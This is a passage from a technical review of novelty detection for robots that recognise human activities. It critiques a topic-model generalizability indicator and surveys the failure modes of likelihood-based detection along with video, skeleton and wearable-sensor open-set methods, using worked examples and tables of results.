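Most likely, the recordings came from Weizmann and the paper names the wrong dataset. The dictionary size fits this explanation, since 1,800 words gave the best recognition results on Weizmann, while 2,000 gave the best on KTH. Alternatively, the researchers may have described Weizmann videos with a dictionary built from KTH videos.

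The general finding that I_G rises with the share of familiar words holds despite the mismatch, but the mismatch affects how far it applies. Weizmann had the largest gap in the leave-one-out tests, so its activities were probably the easiest to use. Jogging and running on KTH would almost certainly share more than 1% of their words.

### I_G and the quality of recognition

Han and colleagues also compared I_G with I_I, their label-based measure of recognition quality. They first did this with recordings of known activities only.

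Because novel activities have no I_I, they then replaced between 25% and 75% of the visual words in recordings of known activities with words generated from a novel activity. Each recording kept its original label. They avoided higher replacement rates because the recording would mostly show the novel activity, and the original label would no longer make sense.

| Dataset | Correlation, known activities only | Correlation, words replaced | I_I no higher than I_G, known activities only | I_I no higher than I_G, words replaced |
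|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizmann | −0.07 | 0.66 | 46% | 91% |
| KTH | 0.04 | 0.69 | 32% | 85% |
| UTK3D | 0.10 | 0.71 | 28% | 90% |

For known activities, differences in I_G account for less than 1% of the variation in I_I, assuming a linear relation. So I_G is almost no help in judging whether the recognizer has labeled a familiar scene correctly. This makes sense because a video can consist entirely of familiar words and still be hard to classify. For example, a clip of someone lifting a box can have a high I_G even if the model labels it "removing a box".

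The near-zero correlation on Weizmann is weak evidence by itself because recognition there was nearly perfect, which left few poor results for I_G to predict. UTK3D is a better test because it had the lowest average I_I of the three datasets. The correlation there was still only 0.10. A robot therefore needs another signal for mistakes in familiar scenes, such as how evenly the model divides a video between activities. I_G may be close to 1 on the gentle curve that could be either walking or turning, even though the model is undecided.

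The design of the test probably accounts for part of the much stronger correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. The researchers combined recordings with six replacement rates. Replacing more words makes a recording less familiar and removes evidence of the true activity, so both indicators fall. This would produce a correlation in the combined data even if I_G and I_I were unrelated among recordings with the same replacement rate. The paper gives only the combined correlations. Separate correlations for each rate would show whether I_G can identify the recordings that the model handles worst.

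Han and colleagues conclude that a low I_G means a low I_I "with high confidence". Besides the correlations, their main evidence is that I_I was no higher than I_G in 85% to 91% of the altered recordings. If I_I never exceeded I_G, a low I_G would guarantee a poor result. But the percentages cover all the altered recordings, including those with a fairly high I_G, so the 9% to 15% that are exceptions could be concentrated among the recordings with the lowest I_G, which are the ones that would trigger an alarm.

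These percentages help explain the straight line in the earlier test. With q = 1/1,250, replacing a quarter of the words would reduce I_G to about 0.17. I_I would then have to be 0.17 or lower in most of those recordings, even though three quarters of their words still came from the true activity. That seems unlikely, so unfamiliar words probably lowered I_G much more gradually in these tests too.

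### Missing comparisons and later tests

Han and colleagues could have calculated AUROC and FPR95 from the values they had. Without these figures, nobody can compare I_G directly with the novelty scores that other researchers have tested. A threshold of 0.6 would fall between the rough ranges for known and novel activities, but the averages don't show how many recordings it would misclassify.

The paper doesn't compare I_G with simpler novelty scores either, such as the share of a video's visual words that never occurred in the training data. In the artificial recordings, this score would have followed the share of unfamiliar words almost exactly, without a topic model or repeated sampling. I_G might still do better on real videos, where a novel activity can consist of known words in unusual combinations, but only a direct comparison could show that.

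The experiments also did not test known activities under new conditions, although both public datasets contain suitable videos. The KTH videos show people outdoors, outdoors at varying distances, outdoors in different clothes, and indoors. Han and colleagues could have trained on three of these settings and tested on the fourth. Instead, they split the videos at random, which allowed all four settings into the training data.

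Gorelick and colleagues provide a set of unusual walks for this kind of test. Their recognizer, which compares body outlines with stored examples, correctly labeled all ten as walking. The distance to the best match was 5.6 for a normal walk, 8.4 for someone walking a dog and 10.6 for someone partly hidden by a pole. In another set, the distance rose from 8.3 to 12.6 as the camera angle changed. At the most extreme angle, walking was still the best match, but the second-best match was almost as close, at 12.7.

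Those distances come from a different method, so I_G might change more or less than they do. But they show that a video can look much less familiar while the label remains correct. Han and colleagues say a low I_G and a high I_I generally can't occur together, reasoning that a model is never correct about a novel activity. That doesn't cover a known activity that looks unusual. If I_G fell sharply whenever someone walked a dog, the robot would often reject correct labels.

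The datasets are also small by current standards. None of the tests used a topic model that covers hundreds of activities, as many video classifiers do. With more known activities, a novel one is more likely to share most of its visual words with at least one of them, which could shrink the gap. Busy backgrounds and moving cameras would add visual words unrelated to the person, which could make a familiar activity look novel.

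The trial on a physical robot measured the results of the whole decision system, so it doesn't fill these gaps. The conference paper by Zhang and colleagues is by the same team, so it isn't an independent test. A limited search of preprints and the web found no later test or reuse of I_G, but it didn't include citation databases and could have missed some. Han's list of later work includes a 2018 dissertation on a different subject, representation learning for robots that work together over long periods.

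## When a likelihood signal fails, and other topic-model signals of novelty

The generalizability indicator I_G is high whenever a topic model gives a scene's visual words high probability, which can happen even when the activity is novel. A novel activity may contain familiar visual words in a new order, combine known movements in a new way, or repeat one very common movement. Checking for unusually high likelihood catches some repetitive scenes. Comparing the mix of activities with the training data catches some new combinations, but neither check detects a change in word order.

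### Familiar words in a new order

LDA uses only word counts. In the earlier four-word example, a step followed by a squat had a probability of 0.0026, and the same four words have that probability in any order. Suppose a robot knows "lifting a box" but not "removing a box", and its visual words come from single frames. Both activities can then produce the same counts and therefore the same I_G, in which case no threshold on I_G can separate them.

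Words that describe motion help because they distinguish an arm moving up from an arm moving down. Duckworth, Hogg and Cohn (2019), in *Unsupervised human activity analysis for intelligent mobile robots*, used words that preserved some temporal order, but their topic model still sometimes confused stacking objects with unstacking them.

Another option is to make the model itself account for order. Freedman, Jung and Zilberstein, in *Temporal and Object Relations in Unsupervised Plan and Activity Recognition*, combined LDA with a hidden Markov model, which learns how likely one hidden state is to follow another. In all five splits of a dataset of daily-activity recordings, the combined model fitted the test recordings better than LDA alone. In one split, the per-word log-likelihood rose from −9.84 to −9.76, which makes the average word about 9% more probable. Training took about 11 times as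 long and testing about twice as long. The test recordings showed known kinds of activity, so the results don't show whether modeling order helps to detect new ones.

### New combinations of known movements

Lunges combine a long step with a drop of the torso. Suppose the robot knows only walking and falling, with the same word probabilities as in the four-word example. A leg swing has a probability of 0.70 in walking and 0.10 in falling, and these probabilities are reversed for a torso drop. A short clip of lunges might contain two leg swings and two torso drops. LDA can model this clip as half walking and half falling, which gives an exact log-likelihood of −1.01 per word. An ordinary walk with three leg swings and one arm swing gets −1.05, so the lunges look slightly more familiar than the walk.

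Longer videos don't solve the problem. As the video gets longer, the value approaches −0.92 for lunges and −0.91 for an ordinary walk. Because LDA lets a video mix activities, I_G can't distinguish lunges from a walk followed by a fall.

Some novel activities share individual postures with known ones. Freedman and colleagues note that squatting and jumping can produce identical posture words. They suggest also recording which objects are near the body, since the ground is closer to someone squatting than to someone in mid-jump.

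### Scenes that score too well

Suppose a model of walking has four visual words: leg swing, arm swing, torso turn and torso drop, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The average log-likelihood per word for typical walks is:

0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 × log 0.05 ≈ −0.87

Now someone holds a rail and swings one leg again and again. Every word is a leg swing, so the average is log 0.7, or about −0.36. With c = 1, the ratio in the formula for I_G is exp(−0.36 + 0.87), or about 1.67. The cap reduces it to 1, so the robot treats the scene as completely familiar. It might do the same if the person's leg were jerking repeatedly during a seizure.

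A video of nothing but leg swings is the most probable single sequence under this model, yet real walks almost never look like that. The chance that a 20-word walk contains only leg swings is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. Each varied sequence is less probable than the repetitive one, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all the probability.

Deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data, can fail in a similar way. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one on photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

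| Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| New photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles | 3.46 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2.39 |
| Images with a constant pixel value | 0.59 |

The model was not trained on house numbers, but it gave them a higher likelihood than it gave photographs like those in its training data. Two other types of generative model did the same, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

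### Why unfamiliar images can have high likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to the house-number images having roughly the same average pixel values as the training images but varying less around them. The researchers could raise the likelihood of either kind of image by moving its pixels closer to middle gray.

A later paper, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes probability density from total probability with an example like this one. Suppose a model places 99% of its probability in a flat sheet 1 unit wide and 0.001 units thick, and the other 1% in a needle elsewhere that is 1 unit long and 0.001 units thick. The density at the center of the needle is about ten times that at the center of the sheet, because the needle takes up so little space, but only 1% of samples come from the needle.

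Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as familiar only if it has both a high likelihood and a high local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data can vary around it. A simple image can fail the second condition. For visual words, a rough equivalent would be to count the different words in a video.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added more noise to an image the less it resembled a set of stored familiar images. This lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images relative to familiar ones. The correction still worked when the model received only noise in place of the original image, which suggests that much of the useful information came from the comparison with stored images rather than from the model's likelihood for the image.

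Models assign high likelihood to unfamiliar data less often in tables than in images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, where its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of the 14 methods they compared. They attribute the difference from images to tables having fewer and more weakly correlated features.

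However, they count a result as a failure of likelihood only if most of the other detectors do better by a clear margin. On one dataset, likelihood's AUROC was below 0.5, but this didn't count because most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. That definition helps separate a faulty method from a hard dataset, but a robot relying on likelihood in such a case would still get warnings worse than random. Visual-word data also resemble images in some respects, such as having many features. Han and colleagues' dictionaries had 1,500 to 2,000 words, while most of the tables had fewer than 100 features.

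### Typicality tests

A typicality test checks whether a scene's likelihood is close to the usual level and rejects values that are too high as well as too low. For a topic model, the novelty score can be the distance between the video's per-word log-likelihood s and the validation average s_val:

novelty score = |s − s_val|

In the walking example, the score for repeated leg swings is |−0.36 + 0.87| = 0.51. If the words in a 112-word walk were independent, about 95% of walks would have a per-word value between −1.03 and −0.71. The repetitive video, at −0.36, is well outside this range. With only ten words, the range widens to about −1.41 to −0.34, which puts the video just inside it, so the test accepts the video.

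Real videos vary more than independent words would, so the developer should set both limits using validation videos. Rejecting the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% still accepts 95% of familiar videos, but the lower limit is slightly looser than it could be in a test that rejected only low values. In the 112-word example, it is −1.03 instead of −1.01.

The topic model in this example describes walking perfectly, so a better estimate of the word probabilities wouldn't help. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) similarly argues that the earlier failures of likelihood with image models don't necessarily mean the models were badly calibrated.

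*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to groups of images by averaging their log-likelihoods. With a model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten, but only about 1% of familiar groups. A robot that needed ten three-second clips for each decision would take 30 seconds to react, which is too slow for a fall. But one clip may be enough if it contains many visual words, because averaging over them already combines a lot of evidence.

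The test fails when a novel scene has an ordinary likelihood. Suppose someone's knees keep buckling as they walk, and 80% of the words in the video are leg swings and 20% are torso drops. Torso drops are four times as common as in a normal walk, and there are no arm swings or torso turns. Yet the average log-likelihood is −0.88 per word, almost the same as the normal −0.87. The test also misses lunges and any reordering of a known activity.

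Nalisnick and colleagues found the same limitation with images. A model trained on photographs of faces gave photographs of animals and vehicles almost the same range of likelihoods as the faces, so the test could not separate them. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can lead to very different decisions.

According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), most proposed fixes still reduce a model's likelihoods to one or a few numbers. In the buckling example, comparing all the word counts with those of normal walks would reveal the extra torso drops.

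### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the trained model with a background model, which describes what is common in general:

log ratio = log P(w | trained model) − log P(w | background model)

A low likelihood ratio suggests novelty. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) after trying to detect unfamiliar bacteria from their DNA. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of DNA letters that were G or C, which varies between groups of bacteria but gives little information about the specific patterns that identify them.

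Ren and colleagues trained a second network, the background model, on sequences with some letters replaced at random, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements damage the specific patterns but keep much of the general composition. If both models describe that composition equally well, its effect cancels in the ratio. The method also improved detection on images.

The ratio could help a robot handle irrelevant movement in the room. Suppose a flickering television produces a visual word with a probability of 0.2 in the walking model and 0.6 in the background model. Each flicker adds log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10, to the log ratio, so a video full of flicker gets a low score.

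The ratio doesn't solve the leg-swing problem if leg swings are more common in walking than in the background. Suppose the background probabilities for leg swing, arm swing, torso turn and torso drop are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. The results for 112-word videos are then:

| Video | Per-word log-likelihood | I_G with c = 1 | Typicality test | Log ratio per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical walk | −0.87 | 1.00 | Accepts | 0.20 |
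| Leg swings only | −0.36 | 1.00 | Rejects | 0.56 |
| 80% leg swings, 20% torso drops | −0.88 | 0.99 | Accepts | 0.23 |

The ratio makes both unusual videos look more familiar than the typical walk. A developer could also reject unusually high ratios, but the buckling walk would probably still pass because its ratio is so close to normal.

The developer also has to choose how much to alter the background model's training data. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using unfamiliar examples that were either simulated or taken from a different source than the final test. A robot's developer could record a few extra activities to tune this amount, but what works best for those might not suit the next novel activity.

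### Better likelihood can come with less meaningful topics

A robot that uses I_G needs its topic model to predict visual words well. It also needs the topics to correspond to activities so that it can choose a response. Improving the model's predictions can make its topics correspond less well to activities.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this with newspaper and Wikipedia articles. They showed people the five most probable words from a topic plus one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find it. This is easy when the topic is coherent. In a second test, people saw the beginning of an article and four topics, and had to pick the topic the model had not associated with the article.

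The researchers compared LDA with two other topic models, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen articles best, but its topics did worst in the human tests. More topics improved all three models' predictions, but the finer topics tended to be less useful to people.

Freedman and colleagues chose the number of topics that gave the highest likelihood on the training data. For a dataset with ten main activities, this gave LDA between 45 and 63 topics. Some of the extra topics may represent useful smaller movements, but a robot couldn't simply match one topic to each activity.

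Han and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using their label-based interpretability indicator to choose a trained model. Chang and colleagues' tests would need some changes for video because visual words have no names. One could instead show people several clips from one topic and one clip from another, and ask which clip doesn't belong.

### Using the mix of activities

The activity proportions θ can provide another novelty score. One option is their entropy, which is higher when the model divides a video more evenly between activities:

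entropy = −(θ_1 log θ_1 + … + θ_K log θ_K)

With three activities, entropy ranges from 0 to about 1.10. It can flag some scenes that I_G misses, but it has the same weakness as softmax confidence:

| Scene | Walking | Turning | Falling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squat | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Walk along a curve | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Lunges | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The curved walk and the lunges have the same entropy, so a threshold that catches the lunges also rejects the curved walk.

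Comparing θ with the topic proportions of the training videos can separate the curved walk from the lunges. If the training data contain similar curves, the curved walk's distance to the nearest training video is close to zero. The lunges are about 0.65 from the curved walk in Euclidean distance, and they are far from every training video unless one mixes walking and falling in similar amounts. A training video of someone walking and then falling could have that mix, which would make the lunges look familiar again.

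Neither score detects a squat with the same proportions as a fall, but I_G may. A robot could therefore raise an alarm when either the word likelihood or the activity mix is unusual, but each extra test can add false alarms.

Duckworth and colleagues used a simple rule of this kind, assigning a clip to its leading topic only if that topic made up more than 30% of the clip. In their main test on the mobile robot, this left six of 493 clips unlabeled. All the clips showed activities from the researchers' list, so the test doesn't show how often the rule would leave a novel activity unlabeled.

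### Creating new topics

In standard LDA, the developer fixes the number of topics before training. A nonparametric topic model can add topics as new data arrive. In a simple version, the probability of assigning word w to an existing topic k or to a new one is proportional to:

existing topic: n_k × φ_k(w)

new topic: γ × 1/V

Here n_k is the number of other words in the video assigned to topic k, φ_k(w) is the word's probability in that topic, V is the dictionary size, and γ controls how readily the model creates topics.

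Suppose 93 words of the squat video are assigned to "falling", γ is 1, and the dictionary has 1,600 words. The next word never occurred in the falls used for training, and its probability under "falling" is two in a million. If we ignore the walking and turning topics, the weights are 0.00019 for falling and 0.00063 for a new topic, so the word has a 77% chance of joining the new topic. If its probability under "falling" were an ordinary 0.0025, that chance would be about 0.3%.

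The robot could raise an alarm when a new topic accounts for a large share of a video. The flagged videos would also give someone examples of the new activity to name. But a moving curtain or a different camera angle can also create a new topic, and lunges may not create one because all their words are common in known activities.

Duckworth and colleagues' robot instead added topics on a schedule, so a new topic was not evidence that anything unusual had happened. The robot started with 12 topics, the same as the number of key objects in the environment, and gained one each day. The software removed rarely used topics, and the robot finished the week with 13.

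The robot also added new visual words to its dictionary as it encountered them. A novelty alarm for every new word would go off far too often, because new words were common in ordinary activities. Of the 22,829 words in the full dictionary, only 3,594 occurred in at least five clips. The other 84% were rare, even though people were doing everyday things such as washing cups and using the kettle.

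Some different activities looked alike. The microwave and water cooler were about 30 centimeters apart, and people stood waiting at both in a similar way. When the researchers used uncut recordings, one topic combined the two activities. If the robot had learned only the water cooler activity, using the microwave might have looked familiar to it.

### Surprise scores and abnormal events

A robot exploring an unfamiliar place can use a topic model to find things worth investigating. It scores how surprising each new observation is, for example by computing its perplexity under the current model. The robot then moves toward observations with high scores and updates the model as it goes. A co-robot can compute the same score but act more cautiously when the score is high, rather than investigate.

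Surveillance systems can use topic models in a similar way to look for abnormal events. If each visual word combines a direction of movement with a position in the camera's view, the model can learn what usually happens in each part of the scene. It then gives a lower likelihood to someone walking in the middle of a road than to someone walking along a pavement. A moving robot would first have to convert image positions to places on a map, because the same part of its camera image shows different places as it moves.

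Continuously updating the model can cause a safety problem. With each update, a repeated activity such as squatting becomes less surprising, which helps an exploring robot move on to something else. But if a person nearly collapses several times, a co-robot's warnings may weaken as the model adapts. To prevent this, the robot could compute its safety warnings with a separate copy of the model that is updated only after someone has checked the new recordings.

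## How well novel activities are detected in video, skeleton and wearable data

Detectors of novel activities do well when the new activity is very different from the known ones and badly when it closely resembles one of them. In tests on wearable sensors, AUROC ranged from 0.98 for separating physiotherapy exercises from daily life to 0.30 for detecting running with a recognizer whose known activities included walking. Results for video also vary widely. Recognizers that accept any written label still tend to pick a wrong label when the right one is missing.

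### Exercises and daily life on a smartwatch

A smartwatch that tracks physiotherapy at home has much the same problem as a co-robot, because a patient may forget to take it off before making lunch. Boyer and colleagues recorded 20 healthy people doing supervised exercises and then at least three hours of other activities. They trained the recognizers on six shoulder and arm exercises and treated all the later activities as novel, but cut each person's recording of those activities to the length of their exercise session.

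They also used two older datasets. In SPARS, they treated two of the seven shoulder exercises as novel. In MHEALTH, a general fitness dataset, they treated three of the twelve activities as novel (raising the arms, cycling and jumping).

The simplest detectors used basic statistics for each window of data, such as its median, its variance and how often the signal crossed its average. One of them measured the distance from these statistics to those of the nearest training windows. Other detectors used a neural network's features or outputs. With ten-second windows and a convolutional network, the AUROCs were:

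| Novelty score | Exercises vs. daily life | SPARS | MHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance, simple statistics | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.898 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance, network features | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| OpenMax | 0.922 | 0.850 | 0.708 |
| ODIN | 0.749 | 0.821 | 0.673 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.597 |

Both distance scores detected novel activities much better than softmax confidence did on all three datasets, but the network was the better classifier. On MHEALTH, it labeled 95.3% of windows correctly, compared with 87.1% for a nearest-neighbor classifier that used the simple statistics. However, the network's confidence was not much better than chance at detecting the novel activities there.

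Boyer and colleagues suspect that the network's features, which only have to separate the known exercises, carry over poorly to other movements. The results only partly support this, since these features did best on SPARS. The choice of network also matters, as nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC of only 0.774 on the daily-life data with features from a second, recurrent network.

A single novel activity can cause much of a detector's poor performance. The network was wrongly confident about cycling when cycling was novel. When the researchers made cycling a known activity instead, the AUROC of softmax confidence on MHEALTH rose from 0.60 to 0.86, while that of nearest-neighbor distance rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

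The best result also needed ten seconds of data. With two-second windows, the score for nearest-neighbor distance on the simple statistics fell from 0.982 to 0.918 on the data from daily life. That is still good, and a robot that may have to respond to a fall can't wait ten seconds for a higher score.

### A tree of activities

McCarthy and colleagues built Hi-OSCAR, a recognizer for body-worn sensors that arranges the known activities in a tree. To build the tree, they train a network briefly and compute the average feature vector for each activity. They then merge the two activities with the most similar averages into a group, treat that group as a single item, and repeat until everything belongs to one group. The tree therefore groups activities by similarity in the sensor data rather than by the meanings of their labels.

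The final network makes a two-way choice at every fork in the tree, using softmax to divide the probability between the branches. The path likelihood of an activity is the product of the probabilities along its path:

path likelihood = p(first branch) × p(second branch) × … × p(activity)

The activity with the highest path likelihood becomes the provisional label. The novelty score is the average entropy of the forks on that activity's path, so a scene scores high if the network gave the branches at those forks similar probabilities.

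Suppose the following robot also knows "sitting down". The first fork separates walking and turning from falling and sitting down, and a second fork separates falling from sitting down. For a squat, the network gives 0.95 to the downward movements at the first fork, then 0.55 to falling and 0.45 to sitting down:

- Falling has a path likelihood of 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52, the highest of the four activities.
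- The entropies of the two forks are 0.20 and 0.69, so the novelty score is about 0.44. The maximum for a two-way choice is 0.69.

Hi-OSCAR can then stop at the second fork and return the group "falling or sitting down" instead of a single activity. It stops at any fork where the entropy is higher than a chosen percentage of the values recorded there for training data. Such a group is more useful to a robot than a plain "unknown" because it narrows down what the person may be doing.

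McCarthy and colleagues train the network to choose the correct branch at forks on the true activity's path and to give each branch a probability of 0.5 at all other forks, which ordinary training would not teach it to do. For example, a clip of walking trains the network to give equal probabilities at the fork between falling and sitting down. Clips of known activities can thus teach the network how to respond to unknown ones, so training requires no recordings of novel activities.

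The researchers tested the method on a new dataset of nearly 40 hours, covering 19 activities and the equivalent of 11 complete participants, with sensors on the lower back and forearm. They left out one activity at a time and trained on the other 18. The AUROC was 0.898 for dragging a heavy punching bag, 0.887 for cycling and 0.865 for standing, but only 0.524 for walking, 0.503 for punching and 0.295 for running. The unweighted average over all 19 activities is 0.66.

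An AUROC of 0.295 means that running usually scored as more familiar than the known activities. The network chose a branch with high confidence because running resembled an activity it had been trained on. The same could happen with a squat. If the network assigned falling a probability of 0.98 at the second fork instead of 0.55, the entropy there would drop to about 0.10 and the robot would receive a wrong label with high confidence.

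Hi-OSCAR's groups for running were at least close to the right place in the tree. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that such small errors are acceptable in many applications. That might be true for a robot that treats running and walking alike, but not for one that has to keep out of a runner's way.

No method was best for every activity. OpenNet, an earlier open-set method, had an AUROC of 0.731 for running but only 0.631 for dragging. Nearest-neighbor distance, which did so well with simple statistics on the physiotherapy data, had an AUROC of 0.465 when riding a tram was the novel activity. In this test, it used features from the same kind of network that Hi-OSCAR uses.

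The tree accounts for part of Hi-OSCAR's performance. Averaged over three novel activities (tram, cycling and sitting), the AUROC was 0.774 with the tree and 0.683 without it. Both versions started from a network pretrained on other movement data. Without pretraining, the tree didn't help, and the AUROC was below 0.58 either way. Trees built from the activity names, using language models or a dictionary, also did worse than the one built from sensor data, with AUROCs of 0.616 to 0.708.

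On average, the stopping rule returned groups closest to the novel activity's proper place in the tree when it was set at the 85th percentile. That setting suits clips that the novelty score has already flagged. If the robot applied the rule to every clip, about 15% of familiar ones would stop at each fork. With four forks and independent errors, 48% of them would stop before reaching a label.

### Evidential training for video

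A recognizer's probabilities don't show how much support they have. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, trained video networks to output an amount of evidence for each activity instead. Evidence e_k can be zero or any positive number. Adding 1 to each value gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the same kind of distribution that LDA uses for activity proportions:

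α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

p_k = α_k / S

u = K / S

The uncertainty u is the novelty score. With no evidence at all, S equals K and u is 1. As evidence for any activity accumulates, u falls toward zero. With three known activities, the results might look like this:

| Scene | Evidence for walking, turning, falling | Highest probability | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0, 0, 27 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
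| Walk along a curve | 14, 13, 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Squat | 0.5, 0, 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Unlike the highest probability, u ranks the squat as more novel than the curved walk, because the walk has plenty of evidence, though it is split between two activities.

Training on known activities doesn't guarantee that a squat will get little evidence, just as it doesn't guarantee the right energy score. If the network computes evidence as the exponential of each raw score, u ranks scenes in exactly the same order as the energy score, so any advantage over energy would have to come from the training.

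Bao and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for being uncertain when the network's answer is correct or certain when it is wrong. To reduce static bias, the tendency to recognize an activity from its surroundings, they also attached two extra branches to the network, which are needed only during training. One branch receives the video's features in shuffled order, and the other processes frames without combining them over time, so both have to rely mostly on what the scene looks like. Training then pushes the main branch toward features that are statistically independent of those in the extra branches.

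The networks learned the 101 activities in UCF-101, a collection of short action videos. Videos from another collection, HMDB-51, served as the unknown examples. With SlowFast, a network that processes video at two frame rates, the full method raised the AUROC from 0.792 for softmax confidence to 0.829, while accuracy on known activities barely changed (96.7% and 96.5%). With three other networks, the AUROC rose by between 0.007 and 0.014.

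Most of the benefit seems to come from reducing static bias rather than from evidential training. With one of the networks, evidential training alone gave an AUROC of 0.771, slightly below softmax's 0.780. The penalty raised it to 0.775, and the extra branches brought it to 0.792.

A separate test by Bao and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a recognizer on ten activities in ordinary videos, then tested it on people miming the same activities in the wrong surroundings. The extra branches left accuracy on ordinary videos at 91.2% and raised it on mimed videos from 26.6% to 34.4%, but the recognizer still got about two thirds of the mimed videos wrong.

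These methods assume one activity per video. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning*, extended them to videos of several people who may each do several things at once. Their network collects evidence for and against each activity separately, so the probabilities don't have to sum to 1. They count a person as unknown only if that person is doing none of the known activities. A co-robot would need a stricter rule, because this one would miss someone clutching their chest while walking if walking is a known activity.

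### Comparing single inputs with the combined answer

Many recognizers combine several inputs, such as ordinary video and optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined answer is easy to predict from the answers each input gives alone when a clip is familiar, but that the prediction is less accurate when the clip is unfamiliar.

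Their recognizer has one output for video alone, one for flow alone and one for both together. Using familiar validation clips, they fit a simple formula for each activity k:

predicted combined score_k = a_k × video score_k + b_k × flow score_k + c_k

For a new clip, softmax turns the predicted and actual combined scores into probabilities. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the novelty signal. Suppose the formula predicts 0.60 for falling and 0.40 for walking, but the combined output is 0.95 and 0.05. The distance is √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.49. With an output of 0.62 and 0.38, the distance would be only about 0.03.

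The signal is more than disagreement between video and flow, which Doorenbos and colleagues found to be a weak sign of novelty. This may be because inputs can also disagree about familiar scenes. On the gentle curve, video might favor walking and flow might favor turning, but the combined output would be their usual compromise, which the formula would predict well.

The full detector adds two signals described earlier, a Mahalanobis-type distance and the raw scores. The researchers trained the recognizer on activities from Kinetics-600, a large collection of action videos, and tested the detector on clips from four other datasets and on Kinetics activities left out of training:

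| Source of unfamiliar clips | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 49.9% | 0.885 |
| UCF101 | 37.6% | 0.908 |
| HAC | 44.2% | 0.862 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 27.1% | 0.909 |
| Average of these four | 39.7% | 0.891 |
| Other Kinetics activities | 63.0% | 0.770 |

On average, the detector wrongly accepted about 40% of clips from the other datasets as familiar, compared with 45.9% for the best earlier method. But it wrongly accepted more than 60% of clips of new activities from the same collection, and some earlier methods did about as well.

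The last row is the closest to a co-robot's situation, because the camera and the room stay the same when someone squats in front of a robot. Clips from another dataset differ in more than the activity. EPIC-Kitchens, for example, contains first-person videos of people in kitchens, so the viewpoint alone could make its clips look unfamiliar.

The new signal also contributed less than the headline result suggests. In two tests, the detector performed almost as well with only the older signals. Leaving out the new one raised the FPR95 from 41.6% to 41.7% on HAC and from 64.0% to 64.8% on other Kinetics activities. The new signal may help more elsewhere.

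Optical flow is computed from the video, so a fogged lens would spoil both inputs. Sound from a microphone is more independent of the video. In one test that treated kitchen activities as known, FPR95 was 15.4% with video alone, 12.8% with video and flow, and 10.8% with video, flow and sound. With sound alone, it was 48.5%.

### Skeletons and activities learned from a few examples

A robot receives activities in a continuous stream, so it also has to find where a novel one begins and ends. In *Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Xing, Boey and Cheng (2025) label every frame of a recording using the positions of body or hand joints and nearby objects. They change the training in two ways.

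The first change, called Mixup, blends two recordings and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% walking and 30% falling gets the label "0.7 walking, 0.3 falling". Training on these blends makes the network less confident about movements that lie between known activities, possibly including lunges. The second change adds a term to the training objective that pulls the features of each activity toward their average and pushes the averages of different activities apart.

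On recordings of two-handed tasks such as pouring milk while stirring cereal, with three of 14 activities left out, the AUROC was 0.846. On a dataset of hands handling objects, with eight activities left out, it was 0.730. On the first dataset, mixup alone raised the AUROC of an existing network only from 0.500 to 0.527. The added training term alone raised it to 0.755, and the two together raised it to 0.841. Switching to the researchers' redesigned network added less than 0.01.

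Most of the comparison networks had an AUROC of exactly 0.5000, which is strange for a score that can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. They may have given nearly every frame the same confidence, perhaps because of how the software computed or rounded it. The new method clearly does better than chance, but its advantage over a well-tuned older detector may be smaller than it appears here.

The same system groups the unfamiliar frames into clusters. This could let a robot tell one new activity from another, and a person could then name each one.

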